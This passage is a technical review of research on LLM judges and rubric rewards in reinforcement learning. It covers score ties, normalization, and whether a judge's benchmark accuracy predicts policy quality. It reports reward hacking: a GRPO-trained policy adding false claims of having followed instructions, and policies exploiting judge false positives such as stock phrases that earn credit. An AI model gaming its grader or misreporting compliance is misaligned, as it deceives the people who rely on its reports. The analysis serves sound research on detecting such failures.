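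Exact ties do remove it. If the second judge rounded its scores to one decimal place, all four would be tied at 1.0.

Ties can also come from the rubric. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for rewriting training questions and their rubrics together. In one example, a model narrowed a vague question about testosterone levels without further guidance, and the new question asked for a figure from a specific medical guideline. The rubric then required that figure and an explicit attribution to the guideline, and none of its six criteria separated the four sampled responses. A judge could therefore mark every criterion correctly and still give all four responses the same score, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from.

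Random error can do similar damage when it is as large as the spread of the scores. Suppose each score contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. This would almost never change the order of the first judge's scores, but it would swap any two neighbouring responses in the second judge's ranking about 24% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores enlarges the errors along with the real differences, so the policy would make full-size updates that were partly in the wrong direction.

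Razin and colleagues raise the same problem with multiplying all rewards by a constant. When variance is low, noise may dominate a gradient estimated from a few responses, and multiplying the rewards amplifies that noise. In their preliminary experiments, multiplying the rewards didn't change the results. They ran the Pythia experiment with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They also used GRPO in another comparison of reward models across starting policies.

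### Which normalization the study probably used

Training software handles this step in different ways. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* argues that all three training methods adjust the standard deviation of a group's scores. Dr. GRPO, for example, doesn't divide by it. Implementations of GRPO itself can also differ. The AReaL training framework's documentation, *grpo series*, describes a default that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

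Xie and colleagues list their training settings in detail but don't say whether they divided by the group's standard deviation. They used a framework called verl, in which users switch the division off to get Dr. GRPO, according to verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* (2025). Plain GRPO in verl therefore includes the division, and Xie and colleagues most likely used it.

If so, the 8B probe probably still gave GRPO a signal. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.0005 would have multiplied the differences between scores by about 2,000 and produced updates of normal size. The more likely problem is that differences in the third or fourth decimal place had little to do with quality. Xie and colleagues could check this by having GPT-4o grade the same groups of responses and comparing the two rankings within each group.

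Software can also prevent such updates. ModelScope's `trinity.algorithm.advantage_fn.grpo_advantage` module has an optional threshold for skipping groups whose standard deviation is too low. It also uses a constant of 0.000001 to avoid division by zero, but that is too small to make much difference to a group with a standard deviation of 0.0005.

### One training run per judge

Xie and colleagues trained one policy per judge, all with the same random seed. Their 95% intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. In the RewardBench 2 study, one closely matched pair of policies finished 0.8 points apart on a 100-point scale. The gaps here are much larger, but so is the overall improvement, and a base model trained with groups of four may vary more between runs.

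Most of the intervals overlap heavily. The gap of 0.055 between the 1.7B and 4B probes' policies could easily come from the choice of 100 questions. The intervals for the 1.7B and 8B probes' policies barely overlap. If those two scores were independent, the 95% interval for their gap of 0.137 would be about 0.04 to 0.24, and it could be narrower because both policies answered the same questions. That difference is probably real for these two policies, but it is the largest of the ten pairwise gaps among the five policies, and the largest of many measured gaps tends to overstate the true difference.

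The evidence for saturation is weaker. A single training batch contains eight groups, and the 12.5% in the table is one of them.

The macro-F1 scores come from different probes than the ones that supplied the rewards. Xie and colleagues trained the benchmarked probes on 2,000 responses, then fitted new ones on 450 responses for reinforcement learning. With the 1.7B model, cutting the training data from 2,000 responses to 500 lowered macro-F1 only from 0.834 to 0.818, but they don't report the same test for the 8B model. If the smaller training set reduced the 8B probe's accuracy more, the 8B reward probe may not have been the more accurate judge.

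Even the original differences are small. The three larger probes scored between 0.835 and 0.864, and the intervals for the 1.7B and 4B probes overlap. When Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 regrade about 100 responses, its macro-F1 against GPT-4o's verdicts was 0.853, so GPT-5 agreed with GPT-4o about as well as these probes did. At that level, a slightly higher score may reflect a closer match to GPT-4o's habits rather than better judgment.

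The benchmark responses also came from sources other than the policy being trained. When Xie and colleagues added responses from two more models, the 1.7B probe's macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741. They don't report the other probes' results on this harder set, so the ranking of the judges might have changed there too.

Two checks provide better evidence that the 1.7B probe's policy improved. In a blind comparison on 100 questions, an annotator from the research team preferred its responses on 72 and the starting policy's on 6. The trained policy's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, also rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. Xie and colleagues report neither check for the other four policies, so the ranking of the judges depends entirely on GPT-4o's grades.

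### QUBRIC's swap of judges

Zhang and colleagues also changed the judge while keeping the questions, rubrics, starting policy and training settings the same. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO using three judges and tested the policies on the two parts of ArenaHard and on PLawBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning:

| Judge | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
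| None (starting policy) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

All three judges improved the policy, and their results were within two points of each other on every test. The smallest judge produced the highest score on two of the three tests. The differences are too small to rank the judges, but they are no evidence that a more capable judge trains a better policy.

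Zhang and colleagues also measured some of the judges' agreement with other graders. Against Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model used as a reference, Sonnet 4.6 had a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of 0.83 and Qwen3-235B had 0.72. Against human labels on 100 verdicts, Qwen3-235B scored higher, with 0.67 to Sonnet 4.6's 0.59. A developer could therefore have predicted that either judge would train the better policy, depending on the reference, but the two policies were about equally good.

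The two judges made opposite kinds of errors on the 100 human-labelled verdicts. Qwen3-235B wrongly accepted 16 and wrongly rejected 1, while Sonnet 4.6 wrongly accepted 1 and wrongly rejected 18. If much of this leniency or strictness applied equally to all the responses to a question, GRPO would have subtracted it out, which could explain why the policies were so similar. Sonnet 4.6 also graded the final tests, another apparent advantage, but its policy still didn't do better. Zhang and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 rewarded longer responses, so more of its policy's answers reached the length limit.

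Changing the judge probably had less effect here than in Xie and colleagues' experiment because all three judges were large, capable models. Zhang and colleagues had also written the rubrics so that a judge could check a response without much knowledge of its own. Their policies had less opportunity to adapt to a particular judge, too. They trained for 60 large updates that covered 8,000 questions about once, compared with 800 small updates that covered 1,600 questions about four times in Xie and colleagues' experiment.

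Another difference is that Zhang and colleagues selected questions partly for reward variance. They kept only questions where the starting policy's pass rate on the rubric was between 20% and 50%, which removed many questions where the responses would have tied. In a separate test, training without this filter lowered the score on ArenaHard's hard prompts from 76.5 to 69.7. Those scores come from a different grader, so they aren't comparable with the table. The filter also changes how difficult the questions are, so variance doesn't account for the whole drop.

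Zhang and colleagues conclude that a judge's general ability matters less than how reliably it applies a rubric and separates good responses from bad ones. They observed that Qwen3-235B produced slightly fewer groups in which all responses passed or all failed. But they report no agreement figures for Qwen3-32B, the judge whose policy did best on two of the three tests, so we can't tell from the comparison whether reliability made it a good training reward.

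## One reward model, helpful under DPO and harmful under GRPO: the ReVeR comparison

Xie and colleagues trained every policy with GRPO, so their experiment can't show whether a judge's value depends on the training algorithm. Liu and Wang compared DPO and GRPO in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (October 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each of four reward models, once using DPO and once using GRPO. Rubric-ARM, one of the four, slightly improved the policy under DPO but made it worse under GRPO.

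### Reward models that write their own rubrics

Each of the four reward models has a rubric generator, which reads the prompt and writes the criteria, and a judge, which applies them to the responses. Benchmark accuracy therefore depends on both how well the generator writes criteria and how well the judge follows them.

Two of the four use a pairwise judge, which reads two responses and picks the one that better meets the rubric. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the older one, Rubric-RM, from Qwen3-8B. To make its training data, they showed a language model a preferred and a rejected response and had it write criteria that explained the difference. A rubric generator then learned to write similar criteria from the prompt alone. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built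 the other, Rubric-ARM. Its training starts the same way, then adds reinforcement learning for the judge and the generator in turn, rewarding each when the final verdict matches the preference label.

Liu and Wang object that criteria drawn from comparing two responses can miss a requirement that both responses meet or both break. For their reward model, ReVeR, a stronger language model wrote each rubric without seeing any response, then scored the preferred and the rejected response separately. They kept an example only if the preferred response scored higher, which happened 73% of the time. They then trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B on these examples, one as the rubric generator and one as the judge.

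ReVeR's judge is pointwise, meaning that it scores one response at a time. It can also write and run short Python programs to check anything that code can settle, such as a word limit or a forbidden term. Each criterion is either a hard rule, scored 0 or 1, or a principle, scored from 0 to 100. With $h$ as the number of hard rules that the response satisfies and $\bar{p}$ as its average score on the principles, the reward is

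$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

The second term is always below 1, so good scores on the principles can't make up for breaking a hard rule.

One of Liu and Wang's test prompts asks for a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. Response A contains 16 and response B contains 13. ReVeR and Rubric-ARM both included this requirement in their rubrics as a hard rule. ReVeR's judge counted the letters with a program and scored A 3.10 and B 2.00. Rubric-ARM's judge, which could not run a program, preferred B in all three repeats, whichever response came first. In one order, it stated that only B met the rule.

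ReVeR has two versions that share this judge. In ReVeR (SFT), the generator learned only by imitating the stronger model. In ReVeR (G-RL), the generator learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on preference pairs.

### The same correlation for both algorithms

Liu and Wang measured preference accuracy on eleven subsets of existing benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. They tested the policies on IFEval, MulDimIF, IFBench and Arena-Hard. The first three test explicit instructions, and code can check the requirements in IFEval's 541 prompts. (This IFBench tests policies and is different from the judge benchmark of the same name.) The policy average weights the four benchmarks equally, and the starting policy averaged 53.9.

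| Reward model | Preference accuracy (%) | Policy average after DPO | Policy average after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | 63.9 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 66.3 | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| ReVeR (SFT) | 68.1 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR (G-RL) | 69.1 | 57.4 | 57.4 |

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and policy average is 0.8 under both DPO and GRPO. In each case, ranking by accuracy swaps one adjacent pair. Under DPO, the pair is the two versions of ReVeR, whose policies finished half a point apart and well above the starting policy. Under GRPO, it is Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, whose policies finished 3.3 points apart, one above the starting policy and one below it.

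Spearman correlation can't reflect this difference because it uses only ranks. It would still be 0.8 if the policy trained with Rubric-ARM had scored 20 under GRPO. NDCG, the measure Ma and colleagues reported, is even less sensitive here, at 0.99, because the error is at the bottom of the list. Pearson correlation does fall, from 0.89 under DPO to 0.52 under GRPO, but it doesn't account for the starting policy either. Subtracting ten points from all four policies' scores would leave it unchanged, although all four would then be worse than no training.

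A developer wants to know both which judge is best and whether training with a judge will help at all. Correlations among trained policies don't show whether training helps. Liu and Wang address this simply, by reporting how much each policy's score changed from its starting value.

The correlation of 0.8 is also weaker evidence than it looks. With four judges, chance alone would produce a value that high one time in six, and these four are closer to two families than to four independent judges. ReVeR's two versions scored higher than Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM on the benchmarks and trained better policies under both algorithms. Within each family, the more accurate judge trained the better policy under one algorithm and the worse policy under the other. Liu and Wang trained each policy only once, so some of the half-point gaps may be noise. The gap between the families is more convincing,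 but the families differ in so many ways that something other than accuracy could explain it.

The choice of policy tests also favours ReVeR. Three of the four test whether the policy follows explicit instructions, which ReVeR can often check with code. This fits its lead in best-of-16 selection on IFEval, where both versions of ReVeR selected responses that scored 9.8 points higher than a single sample, compared with 6.1 for the strongest other reward model. On Arena-Hard, where code can check less, the GRPO policy trained with ReVeR (SFT) scored slightly below the starting policy.

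### What went wrong under GRPO

The average hides how uneven the damage was. These are the results for Rubric-ARM:

| Test | Starting policy | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | 72.1 | 73.9 | 63.4 |
| IFEval, loose | 74.5 | 79.5 | 75.4 |
| MulDimIF | 51.7 | 54.4 | 39.3 |
| IFBench | 33.7 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Arena-Hard, unadjusted | 52.9 | 53.5 | 62.0 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 53.1 | 53.4 | 55.6 |

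Both IFEval rows give the share of prompts on which the response met every requirement. The policy lost almost nine points on strict IFEval but gained nine on unadjusted Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses. Adjusting for style removes most of the Arena-Hard gain, which suggests the responses improved more in presentation than in substance.

If the policies were tested only on Arena-Hard, Rubric-ARM would look like the best of the four reward models for GRPO, even after the adjustment. Whether accuracy predicts training value therefore depends on the benchmark used to test the policies as well as on the algorithm.

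Liu and Wang found a likely cause of the IFEval loss by reading the text around the trained policy's answers. Of its 541 IFEval responses, 133 ended with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of those endings contained an explicit claim that the response had followed the instructions. The starting policy produced 10 such endings and 1 such claim. The trained policy also opened 117 responses with a heading or a bold line, up from 17 before training.

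Such additions can break the rules that they describe as satisfied. If the user asks for lowercase letters only, a closing sentence with a capital letter violates that request. On MulDimIF, the policy failed 63% of the capitalization requirements, compared with 4% for the starting policy.

The loose version of IFEval supports this account. It also tests each response with its first line, last line or bold and italic marks removed, and accepts the response if any version passes. Loose scoring raised the GRPO policy's score by 12 points and the starting policy's by only 2.4, which left the GRPO policy no worse than the starting policy. The additions to its answers apparently caused the failures, while the main text still followed the instructions about as often as before.

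Liu and Wang say the pattern is consistent with reward hacking. They suggest that a judge that only reads can accept a response's claim of compliance without checking it, whereas a program's word count stays the same whatever the response claims. That is plausible, but they don't test it on the judge itself. Researchers could easily adapt Sun and colleagues' self-praise test of SALMON's judge by adding a claim of compliance to responses that break a rule, then checking how often Rubric-ARM's verdict changes.

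The policy trained with Rubric-RM is a partial counterexample. Rubric-RM's judge can't run programs either, yet only 1 of the policy's IFEval responses explicitly claimed compliance. The policy still failed 34% of the capitalization requirements, so claims of compliance can't be the only cause of those failures.

The benchmark scores did not predict the GRPO result, even on the same kind of task. One of the eleven subsets consists of response pairs built on IFEval. Rubric-ARM chose correctly on 70.8% of them and Rubric-RM on 67.0%, but the policies trained with these judges under GRPO scored 63.4 and 75.0, respectively, on strict IFEval. A set of existing responses will contain few false claims of compliance unless someone adds them, so a judge that accepts such claims loses little accuracy.

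### Why DPO didn't cause the same damage

For DPO, Liu and Wang sampled eight responses to each prompt from the starting policy. The pairwise judges then picked the best and worst through a series of comparisons. The starting policy claimed compliance in only 1 of its 541 IFEval responses. If such claims were about as rare on the training prompts, very few preferred responses would have contained one. Rubric-ARM could then have had a strong bias towards these claims and still produced almost the same training pairs as it would have without the bias.

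Under GRPO, the policy wrote six new responses to each prompt, and Rubric-ARM scored them over roughly 540 updates. Any claim that raised a response's score could therefore become more common as training went on. Liu and Wang also used a very weak penalty for drifting from the starting policy, with a weight of 0.0001.

GRPO didn't produce a higher average than DPO with any of the four reward models. The two algorithms tied when the reward model was Rubric-RM or ReVeR (G-RL), and DPO was 1.3 points ahead with ReVeR (SFT). This result may not generalize, because the settings might have suited DPO better. But in these experiments, DPO was the safer choice for a developer with an untested judge.

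### Turning pairwise verdicts into rewards

GRPO needs a number for every response, but a pairwise judge gives only a preference between two. The preferences have to be converted into numbers, and a bad conversion could spoil training even if the judge is good. Liu and Wang address this in one sentence of their appendix, where they state that the pairwise reward models used the online reward of their original work.

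For Rubric-ARM, Xu and colleagues describe that reward in full. For each prompt, the policy first writes a reference response by always choosing the most probable next word (greedy decoding). It then samples the responses that it will learn from. The judge compares each of them with the reference twice, once in each order, and the reward is the share of the two comparisons that the response wins:

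$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{win when shown first} + \text{win when shown second}\right)$$

A response can therefore earn only 0, 0.5 or 1. Using both orders reduces the effect of position, since a judge that always picked the first response would give every response 0.5.

Several features of this conversion could encourage the behaviour that Liu and Wang found. A response earns the full reward whether it is far better than the reference or wins because of one reassuring sentence at the end. ReVeR's formula separates those cases because it subtracts a whole point for breaking a hard rule. The reference also comes from the policy in training and changes with it, so a developer can see the average reward stay near 0.5 whether the responses are getting better or worse.

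Still, the conversion alone probably doesn't explain the result. Xu and colleagues used it themselves to train the same starting model with GRPO and Rubric-ARM, and strict IFEval rose from 72.5 to 76.2. The strict and loose scores stayed about 3 points apart, so their policy doesn't seem to have surrounded its answers with text that broke the rules. The two runs must have differed in some other way, such as in their prompts or training settings, or by chance.

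Their successful run shows a milder form of one symptom. On AlpacaEval, another test in which a language model compares responses, the policy's score rose by 22.7 points, but by only 8.6 after adjusting for length. Two policies trained with the same judge therefore had gains that shrank substantially after accounting for the graders' preference for style or length.

Other work also suggests that pairwise judging in general is not to blame. *Open Rubric System* (2026) compared a pairwise rubric reward with a pointwise one based on the same general principles, and the pairwise reward trained the better policy. Open Rubric System's reward can also include checks run by code, which Rubric-ARM lacks.

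Researchers could test the conversion separately by keeping Rubric-ARM's judge and changing only how its verdicts become rewards. *MatrixReward* (2026) describes two alternatives for its own comparisons, neither of which needs a reference response. The judge compares every pair of responses in the group, and each response's reward is either its share of wins or its rank. If the false claims still spread after such a change, the judge would be the more likely cause.

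ReVeR's success raises a similar problem. It scores responses one at a time, runs programs and uses different rubrics, and any of these might have protected the policies trained with it. Liu and Wang don't report training a policy with a version of ReVeR's judge that can't use Python. They could also have trained one with the reward model from *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which scores responses one at a time but doesn't run code.

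### Different results in the original papers

Liu, Xu and colleagues reported larger gains for Rubric-RM than Liu and Wang found with the same starting model. Rubric-ARM also did better in its own paper. The table compares the results that both sides measured, using the average of IFEval's four scores and the style-adjusted version of Arena-Hard:

| Reward model and algorithm | Test | Original paper | Liu and Wang |
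|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM, DPO | IFEval | 77.3 → 79.5 | 77.0 → 78.9 |
| Rubric-RM, DPO | Arena-Hard | 42.8 → 53.1 | 53.1 → 52.5 |
| Rubric-ARM, DPO | IFEval | 77.3 → 80.4 | 77.0 → 80.3 |
| Rubric-ARM, DPO | Arena-Hard | 42.8 → 59.5 | 53.1 → 53.4 |
| Rubric-ARM, GRPO | IFEval | 77.3 → 81.0 | 77.0 → 73.8 |

The IFEval results for DPO agree closely. For Rubric-RM on Arena-Hard, the final scores also nearly agree, at 53.1 and 52.5, but the starting policy's scores differ widely, at 42.8 and 53.1. Its scores before style adjustment were much closer, at 51.3 and 52.9, so the two papers may have adjusted for style differently. Liu, Xu and colleagues took the starting policy's scores from an earlier paper by another team, so part of their ten-point gain could come from a change in how the responses were graded.

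That can't explain all of it. Rubric-RM also raised the policy's score from 48.7 to 53.6 on WildBench, a test that Liu and Wang didn't use. Rubric-ARM's DPO policy scored six points higher on Arena-Hard in its own paper than in Liu and Wang's. The prompts differed, as did how training pairs were chosen, so there is no single correct figure for how much either reward model helps.

Liu and Wang also co-wrote both earlier papers, so they know Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM well and are less likely to have handled them carelessly. But ReVeR is their new method, and researchers usually put more work into tuning a new method than the ones it is meant to replace. Since there is only one run that helped and one that did harm, an independent team would need to repeat the GRPO run with Rubric-ARM several times before anyone could treat its failure as a property of the reward model.

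### Higher accuracy with less faithful rubrics

The two versions of ReVeR provide a cleaner comparison because they share a judge and differ only in the generator. To produce ReVeR (G-RL), Liu and Wang trained the generator with GRPO on 7,118 preference pairs. Each rubric received a reward of 1 if the judge scored the preferred response strictly higher when using it, and 0 otherwise. Mean preference accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.1%.

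They then measured rubric fidelity on RubricBench, where experts had written a rubric for each prompt without looking at responses. An automatic matcher decided which generated criteria meant the same as an expert's. The F1 score combines the share of generated criteria that match an expert criterion with the share of expert criteria that the generated rubric covers:

| Reward model | Mean preference accuracy (%) | Rubric F1, chat | Rubric F1, instruction-following |
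|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | 63.9 | 22.8 | 32.2 |
| Rubric-ARM | 66.3 | 23.6 | 34.9 |
| ReVeR (SFT) | 68.1 | 32.1 | 46.3 |
| ReVeR (G-RL) | 69.1 | 27.0 | 38.1 |

Reinforcement learning on preferences lowered agreement with experts by 5.1 points on chat prompts and 8.2 on instruction-following prompts. Liu and Wang attribute this to ties. If a rubric has no principles, two responses that satisfy the same number of hard rules get equal scores, and the generator gets no reward. Principles are scored on a 100-point scale, so they nearly always give the two responses different scores. On instruction-following prompts, the share of hard rules in the rubrics fell from 66.1% to 52.5%, and tied pairs fell from 4.1% to 1.4%.

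The extra verdicts were not very accurate. When principles decided an instruction-following pair, ReVeR (G-RL) was right 46.5% of the time, compared with 77.1% when hard rules decided it. The gain from fewer ties and the loss from worse verdicts roughly cancelled out, so accuracy on the RubricBench prompts themselves barely changed.

Some of the lost criteria were explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish. The new ones tended to describe general qualities, using words such as "accurately", "practical" and "organized". If both responses in a benchmark pair are in Spanish, leaving out that requirement doesn't lower accuracy. But a policy in training could start answering in English, and no criterion in the rubric would penalize it.

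The size of the decline is uncertain because it depends on the matcher. For the prompt "how to drink water", one expert criterion was a clear step-by-step structure. The matcher accepted a ReVeR (SFT) criterion about an organized presentation that is easy to follow, but rejected a similar ReVeR (G-RL) criterion about being clear and organized enough to follow without specialized knowledge. The shift from hard rules to principles doesn't depend on the matcher, so this uncertainty doesn't affect it.

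Training with the less faithful rubrics didn't clearly produce worse policies. ReVeR (G-RL) finished half a point behind ReVeR (SFT) under DPO and 0.8 points ahead under GRPO. On MulDimIF, its policies scored lower under both algorithms, by 2.2 and 3.1 points, as one would expect if its rubrics omitted explicit requirements. But under GRPO they scored higher on IFBench, which also tests explicit instructions.

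Unlike accuracy, fidelity ranks the four reward models in the same order as their DPO policies. Under GRPO, its Spearman correlation with the policy ranking is 0.6, lower than the 0.8 for accuracy. A random ordering of four models would match the DPO ranking one time in 24, and the match depends on gaps of half a point or less within each family. The result is therefore only a reason to measure fidelity in larger comparisons.

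## How judge errors and missing criteria grow during training: the rubric reward-hacking study

Liu and Wang found signs of reward hacking, including false claims of compliance, by reading a policy's responses after training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked reward hacking during training. They trained policies with a weaker and a stronger judge, and every 25 updates a panel of three models more capable than the judges graded the same responses against the same rubrics. Any gap between the judge's score and the panel's therefore came from their verdicts.

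### Five candidate judges, two training rewards

The main runs all trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. The judge gave a yes/no verdict on each criterion, and the reward was the weighted average of the verdicts, as in the bread example. The method allows negative weights for things to avoid, but these datasets had none.

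The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Models from three developers are less likely to share the same mistakes, although OpenAI made one of them as well as both judges that trained policies. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the panel's majority vote on the untrained policy's responses to 1,000 prompts in each domain. A false positive is a criterion that the judge accepts and the panel rejects, and a false negative is the reverse. The figures are percentages of all verdicts:

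| Candidate judge | Agreement: medical | Agreement: science | False positives: medical | False positives: science | False negatives: medical | False negatives: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
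| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Only GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B went on to train policies, one in each domain. With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising to the end of training, but the panel's score levelled off about halfway through. With GPT-OSS-120B, the two scores rose together and peaked near the end. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics that physicians wrote. GPT-4.1 did the grading:

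| Training step | Panel score, GPT-4o-mini's policy | HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini's policy | HealthBench, GPT-OSS-120B's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.299 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Initial agreement therefore ranked the two judges correctly, but this was an easy test because they were 9 points apart in medicine and 16 in science. GPT-5 and the two GPT-OSS models were within about two points of each other, and the study didn't train policies that would show whether such small differences matter. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, where the three larger probes were about three points of macro-F1 apart, the most accurate one produced the worst policy.

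The value of the better judge also depended on how long training lasted. After 50 steps, the two medical policies were equally good on HealthBench. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge had improved 88% as much as the other by step 200, but only 62% as much by step 450. A developer who stopped early would have lost little by using the cheaper judge, but could not have used an agreement score from before training to decide when to stop.

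The training reward doesn't indicate when to stop training either, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no panel. They sample responses from the policy with the rubric provided, then measure how much less probable the policy makes those responses when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without being given it. The check tracked the panel's score closely in all four main runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak.

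### How far to trust the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each domain on responses from older GPT-4 models. The panel's members reached macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. By this measure it was as good as the panel checking it, so the panel isn't necessarily right when the two disagree.

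GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The two training judges therefore differed by only four to six points when scored against human labels, but the policies trained with them differed greatly. This suggests that criterion agreement may be useful for ranking judges, but that the size of a benchmark gap is a poor guide to the size of its effect in training.

Panels are also weak because their members make similar mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in training rewards, cites a finding that nine frontier judges carry about as much information as two independent votes. A unanimous verdict from three judges is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges would be.

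### How the errors grew

To see what the policy was learning from the judge's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at newly credited criteria, which the judge accepted at one checkpoint but not at the one before. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by rubric weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Training larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, with GPT-4o-mini on the medical prompts raised the rate by about the same amount.

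Only 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts were false positives, but 39% of new credit was wrong from the start because the untrained policy met few criteria. If about 30% were truly met, which is roughly what the panel found, GPT-4o-mini would have accepted 23.2% of criteria correctly and 10.3% wrongly. Nearly a third of the credit it gave would then have been undeserved, compared with 15% for GPT-OSS-120B. A benchmark that reports overall agreement doesn't show this difference, which matters because the policy learns from the credit.

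Some of the later rise in the exploitation rate could have happened without any change in the judge's behaviour, because once a policy runs out of real improvements, the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the new credit it receives. But GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising while the medical policy's HealthBench score fell, so the policy was also moving towards responses that the judge overrated.

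Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 undeserved credits and sorted the explanations into three groups of similar size:

- **Partly met criteria (36%).** The criterion has several parts, and the judge accepts a response that meets only some of them. If a criterion for the bread question asked for the likely cause and a way to check the dough, the judge might accept a response that gave only the cause.
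- **Implied content (35%).** The judge gives credit for something the response never states. "Leave it longer next time" suggests that the rise was too short, but a criterion that requires the response to name the cause is still unmet.
- **Loose matches (29%).** The response is on the right topic but lacks the specific point. "Give the dough enough time and warmth" is about rising, but it doesn't tell the reader to wait until the dough has doubled.

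These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, but the number of errors differed. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B over the training runs, although it had made only two to four times as many false positives before training. The two counts use slightly different rules, since one requires a unanimous panel and the other a majority, but the comparison suggests that the initial test understated how far apart the judges would end up.

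### Why an error that a policy can learn does more damage

A false-positive rate doesn't show whether the policy can learn to produce the errors. Suppose 20% of a policy's responses to a prompt meet a criterion. Two judges each accept all of these responses and 10% of the ones that fail. The first judge makes its mistakes at random. The second accepts every failing response that ends with "This covers everything you need", a sentence that appears in 8% of all responses, and rejects every other failing response. Each judge agrees with the correct labels 92% of the time.

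The reinforcement-learning objective, which balances the reward against a penalty $\lambda$ for drifting from the starting policy, has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Training to this optimum multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its average reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With $\lambda$ at 0.217, a reward of 1 multiplies the probability by 100. Under the random judge, a failing response has an average reward of 0.1, which multiplies its probability by only 1.6. The results are:

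| | Before training | After training, random errors | After training, learnable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that meet the criterion | 20% | 94.0% | 69.6% |
| Failing, with the sentence | 8% | 0.6% | 27.9% |
| Failing, without it | 72% | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| Average training reward | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Share of failing responses that the judge accepts | 10% | 10% | 92% |

The second judge trains a much worse policy, even though the training reward is slightly higher. The judge doesn't change during training, but its false-positive rate rises from 10% to 92% because the policy now writes the responses that the judge gets wrong. Quality still improves in this example, but it could fall if the shortcut scored higher than an honest answer, as it might when one stock phrase gets credit on several criteria.

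Experiments on tasks with checkable answers show the same contrast. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though rewards were reversed on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed. Gupta and Joshi also cite arithmetic experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) that tested errors a policy could learn to exploit. When the checker accepted any response containing "python", the share of correct answers ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* concludes that a checker's overall error rate is a poor predictor of which of these outcomes will follow.

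*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a test with repeated runs, which are rare in this literature. A policy was trained against deliberately weakened checkers while an exact checker scored every response. Training with one over-accepting checker lowered the true reward in every repetition, and a second one lowered it more.

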